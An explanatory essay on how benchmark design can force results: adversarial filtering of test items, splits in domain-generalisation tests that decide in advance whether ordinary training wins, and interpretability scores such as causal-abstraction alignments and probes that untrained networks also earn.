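By early 2026, leading models were scoring 20–40% on the text-only questions. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This rise is strong evidence that models have become much better at difficult academic questions. The filter gave later models no advantage, and a model with the abilities of 2024 would still have scored close to what models scored then.

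The size of the rise is much less informative because the filter lowered the starting point. The model in the earlier example scored 70% on the full set but only 17% on the filtered one. A later model that answered everything correctly would improve on those scores by 30 points on the full set and 83 on the filtered one. Nobody knows what GPT-4o would have scored on a random sample of the questions experts tried to submit, or therefore how much the filter exaggerated the improvement. The test conditions also changed. Claude Fable 5.2 had tools, while the early models answered from a prompt alone, and most of the questions have been public since 2025.

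Faulty answer keys probably lowered the scores throughout. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged only 668 of the 2,500 questions sound as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Their revisions raised the scores of leading models by 7–10 points on average. They do not trace the errors to the filtering step, but a filter that keeps questions models fail will also keep questions with wrong keys unless a reviewer catches them.

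### The same models on sentences nobody selected

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026), a grammar benchmark, included the kind of comparison that Humanity's Last Exam lacks. Professional linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some correct and some with an error, and models had to classify each one as correct or incorrect. A sentence qualified only if at least two of a panel of five models misclassified it. The team then chose 100 sentences per language, giving priority to those that the most models had misclassified.

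They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every answer is right, 0 for chance and −1 when every answer is wrong. The two best models reached only 0.36, and the median was −0.02. The team also tested five models on 541 sentences that linguists had written and checked but that did not end up in the benchmark.

| Model | Other sentences | Selected sentences |
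| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

These figures overstate the effect of selection, because the team limited the unselected group to sentences that at most one panel model got wrong, which made it easier than a random sample. Still, GPT-5.4 clearly doesn't judge grammar worse than chance in general. Even among the selected sentences, the median score fell from 0.19 for those that two panel models got wrong to −0.35 for those that four or five got wrong.

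Burkert and colleagues kept flagship models off the panel so that sentences would not be chosen because the systems being ranked failed them. To check for bias, they re-scored each developer's models on the sentences that would have qualified without that developer's panel member. Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others, and xAI's gained 0.07. The Grok model on the panel was not itself ranked, so the selection had also lowered the scores of other xAI models. Scores for Google's and OpenAI's models barely changed.

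The paper attributes the near-chance scores to the choice of sentences, but it concludes that models should not yet work as unsupervised grammar reviewers where correctness is critical. The selected sentences support that advice only for rare, difficult errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first place is better evidence, because the selection put it at a slight disadvantage. The team had used that model to break ties between sentences, preferring the ones it got wrong.

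### A question bank cleaned against one model

Filtering can also give false reassurance about a benchmark. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions that Ukraine publishes for appellate judge candidates. Each question has four options, and the wrong ones often misstate the law, so a model may be able to pick the right one without seeing the question. If so, the test partly measures whether a model recognises genuine legal language.

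Ovcharov tried to remove the questions with this flaw. He showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and dropped every item it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 0.204 with the question hidden, below the 0.25 expected by chance. But GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, scored 0.515 on the same items with the question still hidden. Ovcharov added more models in November 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.493.

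Haiku's low score was nearly guaranteed, since the procedure had deleted the items it could reliably guess. The score would have been low whether or not other models could still exploit the options, so it was not evidence that the question bank was clean. It fell below chance because the option Haiku tends to pick was wrong on many of the surviving items.

The filter did find a real problem. On a sample of the rejected items, eleven of twelve other models scored between 0.518 and 0.789 with the question hidden, so most of the clues that Haiku used were available to nearly all of these models. The filter could not remove clues that only a stronger model can detect. Ovcharov considered whether strong models had memorised the published questions, but tests on two of them found no sign that this explained their scores.

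The study covers only one question bank and one filtering model, so other filters may work better. Filtering with several models from different developers would probably help. A more dependable solution is to write options that are no help without the question. LEXam, a benchmark based on Swiss law exams, has four-option questions with answers such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228 on these with the question hidden. This protection doesn't depend on a filtering model's ability, so it should also hold for stronger models.

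### Headroom and shared mistakes

The main defence of filtering is that it leaves headroom. When most models score 80–90% on MNLI, there is little room to measure improvement, and writing harder questions without a model's help is slow and expensive. Humanity's Last Exam distinguished successive generations of models for nearly two years. But Phang's results suggest this benefit has a limit, because the filters that left the most headroom also produced the least reliable rankings.

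A second defence is that failures often carry over to models that had no part in the filtering. DenseNet-121, which has a different design from ResNet-50, scored only about 2% on ImageNet-A. It should have scored close to its usual 90% if ResNet-50's mistakes were unique to ResNet-50, so the result is good evidence that the two networks share weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several of these, including a tendency to associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They also cite a language benchmark on which the filtering model's mistakes did not reliably carry over to a weaker model, so researchers need to check whether failures carry over for each new test set.

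Comparisons between models that weren't used for the filtering can also be useful, with some care. A larger ResNet scored 6.1% on ImageNet-A, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different architecture, scored 28.2%. The transformer may well be more robust, but some of its lead could come from being less similar to ResNet-50, the model used for the filtering.

The same problem affects tests of training techniques. The team trained ResNet-50 in various ways, and the best of the image-mixing techniques raised its score from 2.17% to 7.3%. A technique that merely replaced some of the network's mistakes with others would also raise the score, because the new mistakes would mostly fall on photographs that the filter had deleted. This effect can't explain every result, since two of the changes to training lowered the score slightly. Real improvement could be distinguished from replaced mistakes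 by testing each version on a random sample of the photographs from before the filtering, where a technique that only replaced mistakes would gain nothing.

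## Tests of misleading cues that ordinary training must win or must lose

The relation between training and test data can force a result as firmly as filtering does through the choice of test items. Suppose you train a classifier on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels stand in deserts. The classifier can do well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses this thought experiment to introduce spurious features, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but need not do so elsewhere.

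Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to use chest tubes as a cue for collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so in one dataset many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also showed a tube. Because the tube goes in after the diagnosis, the model could miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet, who are the ones it should find.

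Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training data and minimises the average error. If the cows in the training photos usually stand on grass, that objective does not favour recognising them by the animal rather than the grass. Researchers in domain generalisation have developed many alternatives to ERM. They train models on data from several domains, such as different hospitals or countries, and test them on a domain the models have not seen. The choice of training and test domains is called a split, and it can determine in advance how well ordinary training will do.

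### Colored MNIST, where colour predicts better than shape

Arjovsky's team turned MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into a test of misleading cues called Colored MNIST. The model must tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), the designer first flips the label of a random 25% of the digits, so even a model that reads every digit correctly would match the final label only 75% of the time. The designer then colours each digit red or green. The colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

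*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) treats each picture as two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so you can work out the result without training anything. Over the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%. They disagree on 32.5% of the digits, and colour is right in about 65% of those disagreements. The rule with the fewest training errors therefore always follows colour. It scores 85% in training and 10% in the test, while a rule that followed shape would score 75% in both.

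Without the label noise, shape would be almost perfectly reliable, so the best rule would follow shape and nothing would make ordinary training fail. With the noise, any learner that minimises the average training error well enough must fail once colour's average agreement with the label passes 75%. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulation. As the designer raised colour's agreement in training from 50% to 98%, ordinary training's accuracy on reversed colours fell to 14%, while the shape rule's accuracy stayed near 85%.

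A test can also force ordinary training to fail without using noise. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) identifies two kinds of skew in training data, one geometric and one statistical. For simple linear models on easy tasks, either skew guarantees that ordinary training will rely on the spurious cue, and when both are absent, it does not.

The 10% score on Colored MNIST is no evidence about how often ordinary training relies on misleading cues in natural photographs, because the score would be the same whether that happens constantly or almost never. The test can still be informative about other methods, because the two training domains contain a hint that ordinary training discards when it pools them.

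Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky's team proposed, tries to use the hint. It looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one classifier w on top of it is the best possible in every training domain e at once:

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w minimises R_e(w ∘ Φ) for every e

R_e is the average error in domain e. A classifier based on colour should be 80% confident in one training domain and 90% confident in the other, so no single colour classifier is best in both. A classifier based on shape should be 75% confident in each. Only the shape classifier therefore satisfies the condition, even though the colour classifier makes fewer errors.

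*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this method and seven other special methods against ordinary training. Its test suite, DomainBed, includes Colored MNIST and uses each of that dataset's three domains in turn as the test domain. The table gives accuracies for ordinary training and IRM. In the columns marked "oracle", the experimenters chose each method's settings using data from the test domain.

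| Colour agreement in the test domain | Average agreement in training | Ordinary training | IRM | Ordinary training, oracle | IRM, oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 45% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 50% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% | 72.8% |
| 10% | 85% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

In the first two rows, one training domain has reversed colours, so colour is useless on average and ordinary training comes within about two points of the 75% ceiling. Ordinary training fails only in the last row. Its published average on Colored MNIST is 52.0%, which is far from its accuracy on any of the three splits.

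All nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5% on the reversed colours when the experimenters chose settings without looking at the test domain, using accuracy on held-out digits from the training domains. A network that follows colour scores about 85% on those digits and one that follows shape scores at most 75%, so this procedure rejects the shape-following networks that the designers hoped to find. The guarantee therefore covers every method whose settings are chosen this way, not just ordinary training.

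The oracle result for IRM, 65.2%, is more informative, because ordinary training with oracle selection reached only 30.0%. It shows that IRM can find something close to the shape rule. But choosing the settings this way requires knowing what the test domain is like, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not count oracle selection as a valid way to run a benchmark. The settings matter a lot. *Fishr* (2021) notes that IRM's original experiments used a penalty weight of about 91,257, found by a random search over 50 configurations.

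Adding a training domain can also remove the forced loss. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes two such additions. When the extra domain had a colour agreement of 70%, accuracy on reversed colours stayed far below accuracy elsewhere, but when it had mostly reversed colours, the gap nearly closed. The two-bit calculation predicts this, since average colour agreement is 80% with the first addition, above the 75% threshold, and about 63% with the second.

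### Splits on which the shortcut still works

If colour agreed with the label 78% of the time in the test domain of Colored MNIST, instead of 10%, it would still be an unstable cue and less reliable than in training. But ordinary training would score 78%, while a method that successfully ignored colour and used the shape rule would score 75%.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) call a split like this misspecified. A split is well-specified if the best predictor for the training domain does worse in the test domain than the best domain-general predictor (the best one that uses only stable features). They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for this. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains informally that the link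 between the spurious feature and the label must reverse outside the training domain or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the two-bit example, the link is weak enough when colour's agreement with the label falls below 75%.

Researchers usually can't compute the best possible predictors for real photographs, so they need indirect evidence. The most useful is a pattern that Miller and colleagues found in 2021 and named "accuracy on the line". *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes it as a strong linear correlation, across models, between accuracy in the training domain and accuracy in the new domain.

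The two-bit example shows why this pattern is a warning sign. Imagine a set of models that all read digits perfectly but differ in how much they rely on colour. Let w be the share of disagreements between shape and colour in which a model follows colour. Its accuracies, in per cent, are:

training domains: 75 + 10w
test domain with 10% agreement: 75 − 65w
test domain with 78% agreement: 75 + 3w

With reversed colours, the models that do best in training do worst in the test, so the line slopes down. With 78% agreement, relying on the misleading cue helps in both training and the test, so the line slopes up. A misspecified split would therefore produce an upward slope. Real models also differ in general skill, which raises accuracy in both and could hide a harmful cue, so the diagnosis depends on plotting a varied set of models.

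Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts in data such as satellite images and tissue slides from different hospitals. Most showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. The team lists the few that are well specified and recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old correlations. According to Stanford HAI, the team also found spurious correlations in a text dataset, Civil Comments, which contains two million public comments from news sites.

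The audit changes how to read DomainBed's best-known result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven datasets under identical conditions. Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, and the eight special methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. On four datasets, ordinary training beat the best previously published results. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that larger networks, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning explained most of the improvement over earlier results.

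*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) takes DomainBed to have shown that earlier gains came mostly from inconsistent evaluation rather than better algorithms. DomainBed's result supports that conclusion well, because if the special methods had produced the gains, they should have kept their lead when every method used the same networks and tuning. The result is much weaker evidence that special methods can't help with misleading cues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves observe that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably carries no information about their labels. On datasets like these, the best predictor for the training domains may already be the best one available.

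This is at most a near-guarantee, because actual networks fall short of the best predictor. Ordinary training scored only 47.2% on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, so a special method could have won there by learning the stable features better. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) also proves that when the rule linking inputs to labels varies between domains, a method that uses the domain information can do strictly better than ordinary training, which pools the data.

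Averaging over such different splits makes the ranking depend on which datasets the suite contains. With oracle selection, IRM averages 69.2% across DomainBed and ordinary training 68.9%. IRM's lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, which is designed so that ordinary training fails. Without that dataset, IRM averages about 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%.

Among other things, the team recommends favoring benchmarks without accuracy on the line, which is sensible for comparing methods of avoiding misleading cues. But by definition, the best training-domain predictor does worse than the best domain-general one on every well-specified split. If researchers keep only those splits, ordinary training will again be almost certain to lose, as it is on Colored MNIST. The useful comparison is then how close each special method gets to the best domain-general predictor.

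### Are harmful shifts rare?

Many researchers instead take accuracy on the line as evidence that misleading cues are rare in practice. They reason that if models that do better on their training distribution nearly always do better on other distributions, few cues can help on one and hurt on another. On this view, misleading cues are mostly confined to laboratory tests, and the best way to make a model robust is to make it more accurate. A related view is that a correlation that persists in the aggregate should not be called spurious at all.

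*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether averaging over all test items hides failures on some of them. The team trained up to 4,200 models per dataset on the usual training domains and recorded which test items each model got right. Their procedure, OODSelect, then searches for the subset of a given size on which training-domain accuracy and test accuracy have the lowest correlation. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation below −0.3, the team's threshold for calling the relationship reversed.

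| Dataset | Full test set | Largest reversed subset | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments (WILDS version) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

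For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (problems of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. For Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 on the full set and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 photographs. The procedure tended to leave out bobcats photographed in daylight in the middle of the frame and to keep those that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared.

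Picking items because better models fail on them would make this another guaranteed result if the same models were then used to compute the correlations. The team therefore chose the items with one group of models and computed the correlations on a separate group. A subset that merely reflected the quirks of the first group would not have carried over to the second. The reversal also held when the two groups came from different families of network, such as ResNets and vision transformers, although its strength changed.

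Wrong labels could produce a similar pattern, because a more accurate model is more likely to contradict a wrong label. Two of the team's checks count against this explanation. First, the items that models most often misclassified, where wrong labels should be most common, showed a correlation near zero instead of a negative one. Second, the team tested models that connect images with text and were not trained specifically for these tasks. Their correlation on the selected images stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00, whereas widespread labelling errors should have lowered the better models' scores here too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are robust, because their training data may have included all the images.

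The study is good evidence against the claim that harmful cues are rare, at least for X-rays and online comments. It is less decisive for PACS, where the reversal covers only one picture in sixteen. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. The team could not always identify the misleading cue, and in tissue slides it may involve features that people can't perceive or describe.

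Accuracy on the line is still decent evidence that someone who cares only about average accuracy, and expects a shift like those in the benchmarks, should usually choose the model with the highest accuracy in the training domain. That choice may not suit a hospital that treats many patients with pleural disease.

### When the training pictures fit two rules

In Colored MNIST, colour's reliability differs between the two training domains, which hints that colour is a misleading cue. Suppose instead that in every training domain, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Two rules then fit the photographs perfectly, one based on the animal and one based on the landscape.

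| Picture | In the training data? | Label if the animal decides | Label if the landscape decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow on grass | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Camel on sand | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | No | 1 | 0 |
| Camel on grass | No | 0 | 1 |

On the last two rows, any answer is right under exactly one of the rules. A classifier's accuracies on such pictures under the two labellings therefore always add up to 100%:

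accuracy (animal) + accuracy (landscape) = 100%

A network that scores 90% when the animal determines the label scores 10% when the landscape does. If each labelling is equally likely to be the intended one, every method has an expected score of 50%, the same as random guessing. More pictures of the same kind, a larger network or a better training objective would not help, because the training data are identical under both labellings. Detectors that lack access to the facts that determine the correct answer have the same problem.

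The animal seems like the obvious label only because we already know what the designer wants. A geographer who sorts photographs by habitat could have supplied the same training set and wanted the landscape labels instead.

A high score on a test of this kind therefore shows that the method's built-in preferences happen to match the designer's intention. This can be useful. If networks with a certain kind of pretraining consistently follow the animal, people who want to classify pictures by animal should use them. But the score does not show that the method can work out which rule someone intends, because the designer could turn a 90% into a 10% by swapping the labels of the test pictures. Reporting the accuracy under both labelings would make this clear.

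To be reliably right, a method needs information from outside these training pictures. The simplest source is labelled examples in which the two cues disagree, such as photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) proves more generally that if the training data cover every combination of the stable and spurious factors, and each input has one best prediction that holds in all domains, then the best predictor for the training domain is also the best everywhere. Ordinary training would then be enough in principle, though rare combinations might take a lot of data to learn.

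Another source is an explicit assumption about what can change. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives its method a diagram marking which parts of the data-generating process may differ in the new domain. On Colored MNIST, the diagram marks the colouring step as unstable, and the method finds the classifier with the best worst-case performance. The baselines did worse than random guessing in the worst case. The comparison shows the value of the diagram, which the baselines did not have. The method would fail if someone marked the wrong step.

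Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions "untestable", including the one behind ordinary training, that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. If methods build in different assumptions, the best method should vary with the benchmark, and it does. *OoD-Bench* (2022) sorts benchmarks by which of two kinds of shift dominates and finds that algorithms strong on one kind have limitations on the other. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark could do poorly on another. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. For the chest X-rays, that means first finding out whether the patients in the test set already have their tubes.

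## Interpretability scores that an untrained network also earns

To find out whether a classifier relies on the cow or the grass, one could look inside it. Interpretability methods explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal activations, and most come with a score for how well the explanation fits. Such a score needs a negative control, a case where a sound method should find nothing. An untrained network is an obvious choice because its weights are still random. It has learned nothing about cows or grass, so an explanation of how it recognises them should score badly. On several popular measures, though, explanations of untrained networks score about as well as explanations of trained ones.

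### When does a network implement an algorithm?

Suppose a network reads four bits and should answer yes if both pairs match (x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄) or if neither does. One algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A network could give the right answers without working this way, for example by memorising all 16 cases. Causal abstraction is a theory of what else must be true for the network to count as implementing the algorithm. Its main requirement is that interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

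*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small network that meets this requirement. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are equal only when the first pair, x₁ and x₂, matches, so together they represent B₁. Two more units represent B₂ in the same way for the second pair. Later layers compute the answer from these four values.

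To test this, you can run the network on 1, 1, 0, 1, where only the first pair matches and the answer is no, and then on 0, 1, 0, 0, where the first pair doesn't match. You then run the first input again, but overwrite the two B₁ units with their values from the second run. In the algorithm, the same swap makes B₁ false. B₂ was already false, so the algorithm's answer changes to yes. The network's answer also changes to yes, so the trial succeeds. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

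Large networks usually spread a variable over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations h into a new list of numbers. They decide in advance which of the new numbers stand for which variable, swap those, and convert the result back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

The rest of the network then runs on h_new. The researchers train φ so that the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's, and measure the accuracy on swaps they did not use in training.

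### A map that does the algorithm's work

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits how complicated φ may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
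- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

The second assumption means that a layer's activations identify the input. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so a suitably chosen φ can encode the entire input in every one of the new numbers. The number meant to represent B₁ then encodes all four bits, which determine the value of B₁.

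After a swap, the list contains codes for two different inputs. This combination never occurs in a normal run, so φ⁻¹ can return any activations for it. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to return activations that the later layers turn into the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. The third assumption ensures that such activations exist. The map is in effect a huge lookup table for the algorithm's answers. A different table would work just as well for a different algorithm, such as one that stores x₁ and does everything else in a single step.

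With unrestricted maps, perfect accuracy is therefore available whether or not the network works the way the algorithm does. The likelihood ratio is 1.

### Perfect accuracy on random weights

Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps because a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. The maps were invertible neural networks. In the hierarchical equality task, which is the matching-pairs problem with lists of four numbers instead of bits, the maps reached over 80% interchange-intervention accuracy on a small untrained network.

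They also tried the indirect-object task. A language model reads, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must supply the name Juana. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and chooses its answer accordingly. The team used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from many stages of training. With non-linear maps, alignment accuracy was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size tested (31 million to 410 million parameters), even though these models cannot do the task. The two smallest models still could not do it after full training, and their alignment was then somewhat worse than with random weights.

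The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but the experiments extend the result to untrained networks. They don't reproduce the theorem's result in every case, however. On hierarchical equality, the algorithm that stores only the first item stayed at around 50% accuracy even with non-linear maps, probably because the maps were too small. Accuracy was also low on the indirect-object task when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

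The failure on new names suggests that accuracy on such names could be a better test. A map that has only memorised what to do with Juana and Kristi should fail on other names, whereas a map that has found a real variable for word order should work for any name. Accuracy on new sentences with familiar names did not separate the two. A similar view comes from philosophy. Early attempts to define physical computation required only some mapping between the system's states and the computation's, and a series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too lax. Geiger and colleagues argue that the best way to settle which mappings to allow is to look at generalisation and prediction.

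### Should the map be linear?

Most researchers who use causal abstraction already restrict φ to linear maps, typically ones that only rotate or reflect the activations. Such maps cannot implement the lookup table from the proof. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, and came close to 100% only at the end. A high score with a linear map is therefore evidence of something that training produced.

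However, a network may store information non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found the days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. If a linear map scores badly, the network may lack the variable or may store it non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may contribute part of the solution.

One could instead allow maps of every complexity and report how well each performs. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of the Pythia model's training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. This shows that training made the variable easier to extract, but not how complex a map can be before it performs the computation credited to the network. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear map may miss what is there, while nobody has a principled limit on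 the complexity of non-linear maps. Sutter's team lean towards the linear account of the indirect-object results but concede that they cannot justify this formally, and they advise deciding case by case.

If a class of maps scores 100% on an untrained network with random weights, then a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence that the model implements the proposed algorithm. If the class fails on the untrained network, a high score on the trained model must depend on something that training changed, though that need not be the proposed algorithm.

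### Probes and random labels

The argument over complex maps repeats an older one about probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on activations. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. High accuracy may then reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network computed.

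They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. In the real task, the probe had to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be number 17. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

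| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have done nearly as well on a random version of it. In a second task, where the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Measuring selectivity also changed a conclusion about ELMo. A linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead may just mean that words are easier to identify there.

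High selectivity is evidence that a probe did not succeed by memorising a tag for each word, but it is weaker evidence against other explanations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution to the control is pure memorisation. A probe could memorise poorly and still learn for itself how context decides between noun and verb. Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained the tags by prompting the language model, and this method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison. The paper's other tests indicated the opposite, and it questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone.

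One alternative is to penalise the probe for memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how long a message must be to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a long list of exceptions scores worse than an equally accurate probe that doesn't.

Researchers can also design the control around the particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. The other shuffles the real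 labels among states at the same position, so position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. The paper scores probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, with 0.5 for guessing. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so position alone can't explain the results.

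Probes can also succeed on untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical tests that some came out positive by chance. In the 2025 paper, a simple probe trained on a randomly initialised BERT, a language model, predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. It could do so because even random weights pass on a lot of information about which words a review contains, and a word like "awful" is a strong hint. If a probe did better on a trained network than on an untrained one, that would show that training had made sentiment easier to extract. It would not show that the model uses sentiment for anything. Testing that requires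 an intervention, such as removing the concept from the activations and seeing what changes.

### A truth test that any yes-or-no feature can pass

Probes normally need labels, which is a problem if one wants to know whether a model is telling the truth about something no human can check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to train a probe without them, contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The probe assigns each statement a probability p of being true, based on the model's activations. Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

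L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5, because it is zero only when one of the probabilities is zero. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has this structure and that few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, show that every yes-or-no feature of the questions has it. Let h be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis at all, and set p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

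L = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0 = 0

For instance, h could be 1 when the question has an even number of letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14, so this probe is certain that the answer is yes. "Are cats insects?" also has 14, so it is equally certain that cats are insects, and its loss is still zero. (A real probe's probabilities never quite reach 0 or 1, so its loss only approaches zero.)

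The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. If the activations have more dimensions than the training set has statements, even a linear probe can usually fit an arbitrary feature, whether or not the network has been trained. With more data, the outcome depends on which features are prominent in the activations.

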